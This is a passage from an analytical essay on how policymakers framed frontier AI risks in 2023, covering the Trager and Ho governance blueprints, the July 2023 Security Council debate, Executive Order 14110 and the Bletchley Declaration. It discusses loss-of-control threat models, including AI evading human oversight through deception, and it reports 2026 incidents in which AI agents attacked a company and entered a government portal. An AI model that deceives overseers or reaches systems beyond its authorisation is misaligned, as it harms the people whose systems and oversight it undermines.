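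National regulators would examine the leading companies themselves, because Trager and colleagues feared that international inspectors might learn how to build advanced models and then share that knowledge deliberately or have it stolen. Smaller countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

They confined the plan to civilian AI for three reasons. Companies led the field, and in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI while the US government invested about $3 billion. Regulating civilian AI also looked feasible, and arms control tends to be slow and often fails.

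Within civilian AI, Trager and colleagues started with threats to public safety because they expected states to agree about them. Countries differ over privacy, for example, but all want to prevent large-scale harm to their people. The researchers did not compare how likely the different harms were. They associated many of the most significant threats with frontier AI, and thought the scheme could later cover other risks once states agreed on those too.

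### Frontier AI, defined by its danger

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. By this they meant major physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". They gave four examples of such capabilities:

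- allowing a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing highly persuasive disinformation for individual targets;
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power;
- evading human control through deception.

The first three are mainly dangers of misuse, and the last is loss of control. People worried about terrorists and people worried about losing control of AI could therefore both support rules for frontier AI without agreeing on which danger was greater, so the term is a poor guide to what a document's writers feared most.

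The word "could" also matters, because Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the foundation models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their definition, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. One option was to regulate any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had used by then. The 1,000 chips that would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶.

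"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons to regulate models before release: a dangerous capability may appear unexpectedly, users may get around a developer's safeguards, and a model may spread quickly once someone copies it. Meta's language model LLaMA is an example of the third. Meta announced it in February 2023 and offered access to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted it on several websites.

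Trager and colleagues adopted the definition but left out "could", so frontier AI meant foundation models with capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety. If Anderljung's group was right about the models of the day, a strict reading of this definition might have covered none of them. A compute threshold avoids the problem because it applies whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability.

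### Accidents and extinction

Both blueprints kept the older concerns. Ho and colleagues repeatedly paired misuse with accidents, and they wanted the Safety Project to make systems both more reliable and harder to misuse. They mentioned extinction by name only in a footnote, where they noted that experts disagreed about it. They cited the Center for AI Safety's statement for one side and, for the other, a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

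They also cited the extinction statement to support a different claim, that accidents in high-stakes uses of AI could have serious global consequences. The statement is a poor source for that claim because its one sentence does not mention accidents.

Trager and colleagues gave extinction more prominence. Their executive summary discusses AI-designed weapons, propaganda and phishing, then competition between companies and states, and then the possibility that these risks together lead to catastrophe, where it quotes the extinction statement. They later wrote that future systems "might even pose existential risks", which would make AI safety a central concern for every state.

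In May, Bengio signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, and in July he co-wrote a policy paper that mentioned extinction only in a footnote. This is weak evidence that people described the danger differently to different audiences for political effect, because he was one of eleven authors and the paper had a different purpose from the statement.

### The sources for each harm

The two groups cited ten works between them for biological, chemical, cyber and disinformation harm.

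- **Biological and chemical harm.** Both groups cited *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (March 2022), a computer experiment in which Urbina and colleagues set a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules. Ho and colleagues also cited the August 2021 paper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. That paper reports a scientific advance and is not a study of harm.
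- **Cyber harm.** Ho and colleagues cited a 2023 demonstration by the security company CyberArk of how to create malware with a chatbot, and a forecast from June 2023, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* Trager and colleagues cited Hazell's May 2023 demonstration that language models can write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient), a Washington Post news report of March 2023 on scams with imitated voices, and the forecasts in the 2018 malicious use report. They also cited a 2021 overview of AI in critical infrastructure, for the weaknesses that AI can introduce into the systems that use it.
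- **Disinformation.** Both groups cited a threat assessment by Goldstein and colleagues (January 2023) of how language models might help influence operations. Ho and colleagues added an NPR news report from May 2023 on fake pictures of an explosion at the Pentagon, and Trager and colleagues the 2018 report again.

None of the ten is an uplift study, and there is none elsewhere in the July paper's 51 references or the August paper's 153 footnotes. Trager and colleagues did cite a March 2023 update from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a May 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. They used both to argue that regulators could set some safety tests without learning companies' technical secrets, and reported no uplift results.

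The support is weakest for biological weapons. Trager and colleagues cited only the 2022 experiment, which was about chemistry, for the claim that AI can contribute to the spread of "biological or chemical weapons". In the July paper, the only source specific to biology is the one on AlphaFold. AlphaFold's success shows that AI can solve hard problems in biology, but the link from there to a weapon rests only on the authors' judgement.

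The drug-discovery model and AlphaFold are also the wrong kind of system for the argument, because they are specialised tools and Ho and colleagues defined advanced AI as highly capable and general-purpose. Anderljung and colleagues explicitly excluded even dangerous narrow models from frontier AI. They gave models that optimise for toxicity as an example, citing the same 2022 experiment. They thought targeted laws would suit such models better, partly because a developer who builds one intends, or at least foresees, the harm.

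The domestic paper came closer to addressing what a chatbot adds. Anderljung and colleagues cited an April 2023 demonstration in which Boiko and colleagues connected a language model to the internet and an automated laboratory. In some cases the model would outline and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues also cited a June 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues, on whether language models could widen access to dual-use biotechnology, to support the advice that DNA synthesis companies should screen for dangerous sequences. On cyberattacks, they acknowledged that AI that finds software flaws might help defenders more than attackers.

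Both studies were public before the two international blueprints appeared. Five people co-wrote both the domestic paper and the July blueprint. The blueprint described AI as "already capable" of inventing dangerous chemicals, while the domestic paper said that the foundation models in use did not yet seem severely dangerous. These statements are compatible because the blueprint's was about AI of any kind, but a government deciding what to do about chatbots needed the one about foundation models.

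Six of the ten cited works are from 2023, and all six are about cyber harm, scams or disinformation. New material may therefore have drawn the authors' attention to those subjects, although the release of ChatGPT would also explain their interest. The chemical and biological sources are from 2021 and 2022, so they cannot explain why concern about biological misuse of chatbots grew in 2023.

GPT-4 was less than four months old when the first blueprint appeared, and recruiting people for a controlled trial takes time, so it would be unfair to treat the missing uplift study as proof that the authors did not care about evidence. Ho and colleagues also pointed out how little research existed on the risks of advanced AI, compared with the 14,000 scientific papers behind a recent IPCC assessment, and proposed that their Commission encourage more. But their sources could not support the impression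 that general-purpose models already made chemical and biological attacks easier.

### From the harm to the institution

Misuse is a reason to want common standards in every country. Suppose a company in one country trains a model, a firm in a second country offers a copy without safeguards, a fraudster in a third uses it, and the victims live in a fourth. Inspectors could examine how the original company trained and protected the model, but only the second country's government could make the firm there restore the safeguards. If the second country had no suitable law, the other three would remain exposed however strict their own laws were. The IAIO is designed for this situation and gives the second country a commercial reason to regulate.

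Inspecting a small number of sites makes more sense for a superintelligence project, because few organisations could afford one, and OpenAI's comparison with the IAEA fits that case. Trager and colleagues doubted that the comparison suited civilian AI. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, a slow and highly political process, whereas a national regulator could act against a company at once.

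The type of harm determines the choice of institution less than this contrast implies. A ban on superintelligence also needs every country with enough chips to take part, which is why the plan for a single world laboratory relied on each member state to police its own cloud companies. The wish to protect companies' secrets, which favours national regulators over international inspectors, would apply whichever danger took priority. The main difference is whether the international body judges governments or inspects laboratories.

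The licences suggested for the IAIO are also better suited to controlling large training runs than to preventing much of the misuse described in the proposal, since writing fraudulent emails or spreading false pictures may not require a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues recognised this difficulty for their own Governance Organization, observing that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

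Trade restrictions have a similar gap. Trager and colleagues wanted regulators to make companies protect their models against copying, and admitted that export controls would have to develop further because software is harder to control than physical goods. If a model were copied anyway, an import ban would still put pressure on a business that wanted to sell products built with it, but not on a person who downloaded it to commit fraud and had nothing to export.

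## The UN Security Council debate of July 2023

On 18 July 2023, the UN Security Council held its first formal debate on AI, in which its fifteen member states described their concerns about the technology. The debate took place between the publication of the two blueprints, which were written by researchers who did not speak for any government.

### The British invitation

The United Kingdom, which held the Council's rotating presidency in July 2023, convened the meeting and sent members a concept note beforehand setting out what it wanted to discuss. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by an organisation that follows the Council's work, the note described how AI could help the UN analyse conflicts, monitor ceasefires and support mediation. The note attributed the dangers to misuse by states and others, who might use AI to spread disinformation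 and hate speech, strengthen their cyberattacks, or design biological weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

Britain asked how members could promote the safe and responsible development of AI while seizing its benefits. It also asked how the UN could use AI in its own work for peace and security, and how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would worsen conflicts.

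The three kinds of misuse from the blueprints were therefore on the agenda before anyone spoke, and what the speakers said partly reflects Britain's choice of subject as host. Britain was also promoting the Bletchley Park summit, which it had announced six weeks earlier, and Security Council Report described the debate as part of a wider British campaign for attention to AI. That fits the idea that misuse becomes more prominent when a host needs a subject for a summit. But the Council deals with threats to international peace, so a host with no summit to promote would probably have listed weapons and attacks too.

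### Guterres puts the largest risk last

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023) briefly mentioned discrimination and surveillance, then turned to the dangers to peace, starting with malicious use. He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on an enormous scale, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He then said that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) could be "a defining moment" for disinformation and hate speech. He went on to accidents, malfunctioning systems and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He mentioned "much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks" only after these, saying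 that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of them.

He attributed the warning to others, but he also relied on it. Later in the speech he argued that the UN was the right place to govern AI. Its Charter speaks of protecting succeeding generations, which he said gives it a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and AI "poses just such a risk". The order in which he listed his concerns therefore doesn't show how much his argument relied on this one.

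Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC, three of the precedents that Ho and colleagues had also used. He saw a difficulty with the nuclear comparison because AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. OpenAI's idea of tracking chips and electricity would not solve the problem of tracing existing models, and Guterres noted that powerful models were already widely available to the public.

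He cited no study of the harms he put first. He gave figures for ChatGPT's users and for AI's possible economic value, and mentioned the UN human rights chief's alarm over evidence of bias. He said cyberattacks were already happening but named no incident or source.

### Clark on biology, Zeng on extinction

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, traced the threats to AI systems' potential for misuse and to their unpredictability, which he said was made worse by the small number of companies developing them. As an example of misuse, he said that a system that helps people understand biology "may also be one that can be used to create biological weapons". He compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. Users find purposes for AI systems that the developers did not foresee, he said, and the systems may behave chaotically in ways that nobody noticed during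 development.

The verbatim record of the debate, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), contains these remarks. Clark cited DeepMind's research on teaching an AI system to play old computer games to illustrate ten years of progress. He cited nothing for the biology example, and by saying "may" he claimed only a possibility. He also told the Council that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems for misuse, and that policy without good measurement would fail. He did not mention the biological tests that Anthropic had been running on its own models and would describe publicly later that month. Better testing suited Anthropic, which already did some, but Clark was right that governments lacked it.

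Clark did not mention extinction, although Dario Amodei, who ran his company, had signed the statement on it seven weeks before. This seems to fit a pattern of discussing misuse with officials and superintelligence with colleagues, but the setting did not force that choice on him. The next speaker, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the same diplomats that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades. He wanted the Council to set up a working group on near-term and long-term challenges together.

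### What the eighteen speakers named

The table below covers all 18 speeches, by three briefers (Guterres, Clark and Zeng) and 15 member states. It counts a speaker once for each harm they named, however briefly, as something AI might cause or states should prevent. The third column also includes speakers whose wording is ambiguous.

| Harm | Clear mentions | With doubtful cases | Doubtful cases |
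|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 14 | 15 | Japan |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | 14 | United Kingdom, United States |
| Cyberattacks | 8 | 11 | Brazil, Russia, United Arab Emirates |
| Biological or other mass-casualty weapons | 7 | 7 | None |
| Loss of control or extinction | 5 | 8 | Clark, Japan, Albania |

Some speakers were hard to classify. Japan's minister mentioned disinformation only as something AI could help to counter. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, spoke of accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield, and the American delegate spoke of "autonomy" in military AI. Brazil and Russia named cyber threats only in passages that a chatbot had written for them, and the Emirati minister mentioned the targeting of critical infrastructure but not hacking. On loss of control, Clark spoke of chaotic behaviour, which falls short of a system escaping its makers. Japan's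 minister said people should control AI and "not the other way around", and Albania's delegate reported only that "more alarmist" people feared for civilisation. Another reader might classify two or three speakers differently, which could change the order of the lower rows but would leave disinformation and autonomous weapons above loss of control.

Only three of the seven speakers in that row, Clark and the delegates of Brazil and Albania, specifically warned that AI could help to design a pathogen or make a biological weapon. Zeng and Ecuador's delegate mentioned only nuclear weapons, Cleverly referred to weapons of mass destruction in general, and Guterres mentioned biotechnology without explaining what AI would do with it.

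None of the 18 speakers cited a study of how much AI helps someone to do harm. Brazil's delegate came closest when he mentioned "the news" that computer systems could develop poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. He probably had in mind the 2022 drug-discovery experiment that both blueprints cited. The French delegate warned that generative AI could intensify information warfare and pointed to disinformation campaigns in Mali, the Central African Republic and Ukraine, but did not say that anyone had used AI in them.

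Russia's delegate objected that the British note gave no concrete arguments for a link between AI and international security. To make the point, he read out a chatbot's answer when asked whether AI threatened peace. It listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, the three harms that rank highest in the table. Chatbots tend to reproduce what is common in the text they learned from, so the match suggests that diplomats were repeating a list that was already common. Guterres, Clark, and the delegates of Brazil and Mozambique all mentioned ChatGPT, which supports the view that its release influenced the agenda more than any experiment did.

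Mozambique's deputy foreign minister drew the clearest link between evidence of AI's risks and the need for an institution to govern it. According to the verbatim record, he said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, instead reports that he noted the "credible evidence" that AI poses a real risk and concluded that an agreement is therefore crucial. Anyone who relied on the summary would think that Mozambique had claimed to have evidence, when its minister had only said what states should do if evidence emerged.

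### States had been discussing autonomous weapons

Twelve speakers raised autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select a target and apply force without further human intervention. Security Council Report's account of the British note does not list these weapons among the dangers. They came up because earlier diplomacy had focused on them. Boulanin wrote in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter of a disarmament yearbook, that for a decade the international policy community had discussed AI and security almost exclusively in terms of autonomous weapon systems.

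The talks on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of the early 1980s that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. By 2023, most states taking part supported a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. But the group worked by consensus, and in May 2023 it could agree on little more than that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. Boulanin called the formula "rather tautological". On 1 November, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, states that wanted faster progress took the subject to a UN General Assembly committee and won a vote there by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

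The superintelligence papers of 2013 to 2021 played no visible part in this process. When states began to discuss general-purpose models in 2023, they were adding a subject to a debate about weapons, not giving up an earlier concern with superintelligence. The claimed shift from superintelligence to misuse describes some researchers, campaigners and company leaders much better than it describes governments. A few delegates were even moving in the opposite direction, raising worries that go well beyond the rules for a battlefield weapon. China's ambassador wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", and Ecuador's asked how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us".

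Boulanin attributed the Council's new interest partly to ChatGPT and partly to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". In its recommendations to policymakers the following month, the institute said that people could misuse generative AI to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. This difference may not have been tactical, since a policy paper has room for more dangers than an open letter. But the institute, while campaigning to halt the most powerful systems, had also given officials a warning in terms they already used.

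Misuse was easy to add to the agenda because states had long experience of arms control and existing forums could take it up. The delegates of Brazil and Russia referred the Council to a UN working group on the security of information technology. Guterres called for only one binding treaty with a deadline, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control, which he wanted states to negotiate by 2026. No delegate proposed inspecting AI companies' laboratories, and Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

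### From an advisory body to the briefing of 2026

Guterres announced one new institution, a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He wanted it to report by the end of 2023 on options for governing AI globally, but did not give it a particular danger to work on. A task this broad could satisfy governments worried about bias as well as those worried about extinction. The body began work in October 2023. Two years later, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel, which Yoshua Bengio was co-chairing by 2026.

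In July 2023, Guterres listed malicious use and existential risk separately. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another Council meeting on AI in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). At a debate in September 2025, speakers warned that misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially by armed forces, could itself be an existential threat to humanity, according to the UN's summary (*‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*).

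On 23 September 2026, France brought the heads of three AI companies before the Council. Amodei warned that AI could enable "bioterrorists to create biological weapons" and that models' capabilities could outrun their developers' ability to control them, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Clark, from the same company, had named these two sources of threat in the same order three years earlier, but Amodei used much stronger terms. Clark had spoken of subtle problems in a system after its release, while Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly.

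Amodei also asked for more than Clark, who had recommended better testing. He wanted common testing standards, agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

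*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who in May 2023 had asked for an agency to oversee superintelligence, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He and Amodei both wanted states to set safeguards through the Council.

Loss of control was now being reported as well as forecast. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said his firm had fought off a cyberattack by AI. *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reported that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. The same day, Australia's prime minister said that another OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics portal in June. Both incidents show present systems acting against their makers' intentions, and no speaker in 2023 had offered a documented case of this.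 Neither incident involved a superintelligence, and neither can be used to estimate how likely extinction is.

The meeting ended without an agreement. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that concern about controlling AI was no reason to pause its development or constrain it with new global structures. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump had announced the term the day before, according to RMF24. Only Zeng had used the word in the 2023 debate, and he meant a machine with no reason to protect humankind.

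## The US executive order and the Bletchley Park summit

The Security Council debate of July 2023 created no obligations. Governments went further that autumn, issuing three texts within three days. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed legal duties on some AI developers, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies published a voluntary code of conduct. On 1 November, the countries meeting at Bletchley Park agreed to a declaration about the risks of frontier AI.

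### Three dangers in a definition

The American duties depended on a new legal term, the "dual-use foundation model". The definition appears in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It describes a large general-purpose model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how it might do so:

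- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The order's definition does not mention disinformation. Its list of examples is open, since it begins "such as by", and an official could have argued that a flood of false news also endangered national security. Biden mentioned disinformation in the order's opening section, alongside fraud, discrimination and bias. He also gave officials separate instructions on detecting and labelling AI-generated content, which applied whether or not a model met the definition.

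Anderljung and colleagues had given four examples of dangerous capabilities in "Frontier AI Regulation" that July. Three closely match the three in the order, which leaves out persuasive disinformation. The order cites no research for its definition, so the drafters may have known the paper or simply talked to the same people. Loss of control remained in an American legal text, alongside two dangers of misuse, as a property that officials might look for in a real model.

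Developers of such models had to report to the federal government their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government's standards agency issued guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, software vulnerabilities, "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication. The quoted phrase could cover propaganda, though it more naturally describes a model that operates other programs. The reporting rules did not require developers to obtain a licence.

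The order covered biology in the most detail. It required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate within 180 days how far people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially biological ones. The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Companies' reporting duties were due to begin within 90 days. Requiring companies to report first is defensible for a rule meant to collect information, but it also shows that Biden's officials did not regard the size of the danger as settled.

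The order encouraged companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, and it told agencies that fund life-science research to make grant-holders buy from suppliers that did. This measure made sense whatever the studies found, because screening can stop an attacker whether they learned the method from a textbook or a chatbot.

### Five times GPT-4

The order also set compute thresholds for reporting, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined better conditions. The reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster whose machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

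Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. The table compares that figure with the two thresholds. It uses the same 1,000 chips as before, and a cluster just at the reporting limit that, unrealistically, runs at its full theoretical speed.

| Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
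| 10²³ (biological threshold) | One two-hundredth | 2.9 days | 17 minutes |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, estimated) | Equal | 1.6 years | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁶ (general threshold) | Five times | 7.9 years | 11.6 days |

GPT-4 fell well short of the executive order's general threshold. Biden's officials justified the rule largely by the risk of misuse, which people associated with models already on sale, but they aimed it at models that companies had yet to train. OpenAI's proposal in May had also excluded existing models, and the order's threshold matches an option in "Frontier AI Regulation".

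There was good reason to cover future models, since a duty to report training plans comes too late for a model that is already on sale. The order also asked the Department of Energy for tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do. But the focus on future models makes the reporting rule hard to judge by experiment. A trial showing that GPT-4 gave would-be attackers no help would not have counted against the rule, because it was based on a forecast about GPT-4's successors.

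A fixed threshold is also poorly suited to preventing misuse. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit, cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 5 × 10²⁵ a year later, and the developer would not have to report the model. Unless the Secretary of Commerce used the power to lower the threshold, the rule would catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later ones that needed less compute. The first model matters most to someone who fears one uncontrollable system, but a terrorist can wait for a later one.

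The biological threshold, 1,000 times lower, is more closely tied to the danger it addresses. However, it fits the definition poorly, because a model trained mainly on DNA is hardly "trained on broad data" or useful in many contexts. The summer's two international blueprints had used specialised scientific tools as evidence about general-purpose AI, whereas the order at least set a separate threshold for such tools.

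The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report to the US government any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The threshold was again provisionally set at 10²⁶ operations. Hausenloy and colleagues had also wanted to use cloud companies that month, but to stop large training runs everywhere.

### How Britain chose the subject

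In July, the British note for the Security Council had listed disinformation and hate speech, cyberattacks, and biological and other weapons. By the autumn, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, instead announced a focus on the risks of misuse, for example in biological or cyber-attacks, and of loss of control over advanced systems. Misinformation, bias and mass automation were outside the focus.

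Within about three months, loss of control had joined the list and misinformation had left it. Officials wrote that they did not wish to minimise misinformation, but that existing processes could handle it best, including the Council of Europe's work and the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 was writing its code. They did not claim that new evidence had made it less harmful. This diplomatic division of labour partly fits the convenience explanation, since a new summit needed a subject that other forums had not claimed. But a government that wanted only familiar, manageable problems would probably not have chosen loss of control.

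The definition of "frontier" also affected which models were discussed. Four AI companies had launched an industry body in July and defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, critics thought this would let the companies' current products escape regulation. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the term a moving target that left existing models out. The UK government instead used "match or exceed", which brought GPT-4 and its nearest rivals into the discussion. Its definition still left out weaker general-purpose models, even though people could misuse those too.

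The discussion paper, which officials published a week before the summit, covered more ground than the summit's stated focus. It began with harms to society, such as bias and a degraded supply of information, continued with misuse, and ended with loss of control. Disinformation appeared under misuse, as a deliberate act. The paper was not a statement of policy, and its authors were careful about what they knew:

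- **Biology and chemistry.** They called the impact of current systems on security "still limited". They also wrote that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was then running a trial that did.
- **Cyberattacks.** They judged the uplift from current models limited, because the models often gave false or useless answers, though AI was already saving skilled attackers time.
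- **Disinformation.** They reported some evidence that AI-generated content was already helping campaigns.
- **Loss of control.** They called it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and found that no current system could survive and spread on its own.

These authors asked about marginal risk, which neither of the summer's blueprints had addressed, and admitted that they could not answer the question. Their evidence was strongest for disinformation, which the summit's organisers had left to others, so the British choice of subject did not follow the strength of the evidence about existing models. The organisers could reasonably reply that a pathogen might kill far more people than a false news story, and that a summit about future models should not wait for proof. Because that reply depends on how severe the harm could be, it supports attention to loss of control at least as well as attention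 to misuse.

The summit's timetable reflected the UK government's order of priorities. The programme began the first day's discussions with misuse, followed by unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and effects on society. When the government announced its risk papers that October, it also put misuse by non-state actors first.

### The Declaration, clause by clause

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It opens with AI's benefits and its existing uses in daily life, from housing to justice. The third paragraph acknowledges risks in these areas. It mentions human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, as well as the danger of manipulated or deceptive content, and calls all these issues "critically important".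 The signatories welcomed work on these issues elsewhere but proposed little else to address them.

The fourth paragraph turns to frontier AI, and almost every phrase in it bears on the claimed shift.

The Bletchley Declaration states that substantial risks "may arise from potential intentional misuse" or from unintended problems in controlling AI and aligning it with what people want. It lists misuse first but does not rank the two. The words "may" and "potential" leave open whether either risk exists yet. The declaration attributes the risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which any government could accept without endorsing a particular experiment.

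The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" refers to both loss of control and misuse, so the sentence covers a model that hacks a network against its developers' wishes as well as a criminal who uses a model to hack one. The Declaration does not use the word "weapon".

The Bletchley Declaration next mentions disinformation, which it treats as an existing problem that frontier AI "may amplify". Disinformation had been the most widely shared concern at the Security Council. The declaration included it as the last item in a sentence, although the summit's organisers had wanted to handle it elsewhere.

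The paragraph then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories again gave equal weight to misuse and accident. They did not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", though "catastrophic" could include what those words imply. As with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May, people who disagreed about what would cause a disaster could sign the same text.

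The Declaration's remedies are modest. It gives developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies according to national circumstances, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The Declaration sets no threshold, requires no inspections and creates no agency. None of the institutions proposed in the May post or the summer blueprints had enough support to appear in it, even as an aim.

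### Existing models, according to the chairs

The clearest statements about the models of 2023 come from the eight discussions on the summit's first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the main points, which officials agreed with each chair and published as a record, not as policy.

The group on misuse, under the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems "make it slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and expected the risk to grow with later models. Even with the word "slightly", this claim goes further than the previous week's discussion paper, which had found it unclear whether the models added anything to a web search. The summary cites no source for the stronger claim. A participant may have had better evidence, or "easier" may have meant easier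 than working without any tools, which is a much weaker claim. A few lines later the summary calls the risks to the public "significant", and a reader who misses "slightly" will come away with a finding that nobody had published.

The group on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, was more reassuring about current systems. It said they were "relatively easily controlled", because they needed people to prompt them, generally failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world, and that they posed no existential risk. The group thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human oversight, but it found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, whether through misuse, misaligned goals or inadequate control.

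The same group nonetheless discussed the toughest remedy, suggesting that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier AI development while safety research continued. The misuse group asked for safeguards, testing and urgent joint action by governments. Before ChatGPT, those who proposed the strongest institutions had usually feared AGI, and this pattern held at Bletchley Park even though the speakers now included ministers.

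The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing, but disagreed over which risks to prioritise. Many wanted governments to put equal effort into tackling existing harms, including false stories about candidates, AI-assisted crime and discrimination. Civil-society groups and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point outside the meeting. Military AI, a prominent subject at the Security Council, was "not the main subject of discussion on either day".

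Some participants also suggested that governments should in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Miotti and Wasil had asked for that burden of proof in their paper for the summit. The UK government listed the idea among those to revisit at later meetings. On 2 November, countries and companies agreed on a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release, so the practical response again focused on models that did not yet exist.

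Not all observers saw the summit as being about misuse. CSIS, an American policy institute, judged in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the meeting had brought long-term AI risks to the forefront of the safety debate. That reading is fair if "long-term" includes loss of control, which was the subject of a separate discussion at the summit and of half of the Declaration's central sentence. Someone who knew only the earlier superintelligence papers might say that the summit had moved towards misuse, while a diplomat who had spent ten years on autonomous weapons would have noticed that loss of control was now on the agenda.

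### The G7 code keeps disinformation

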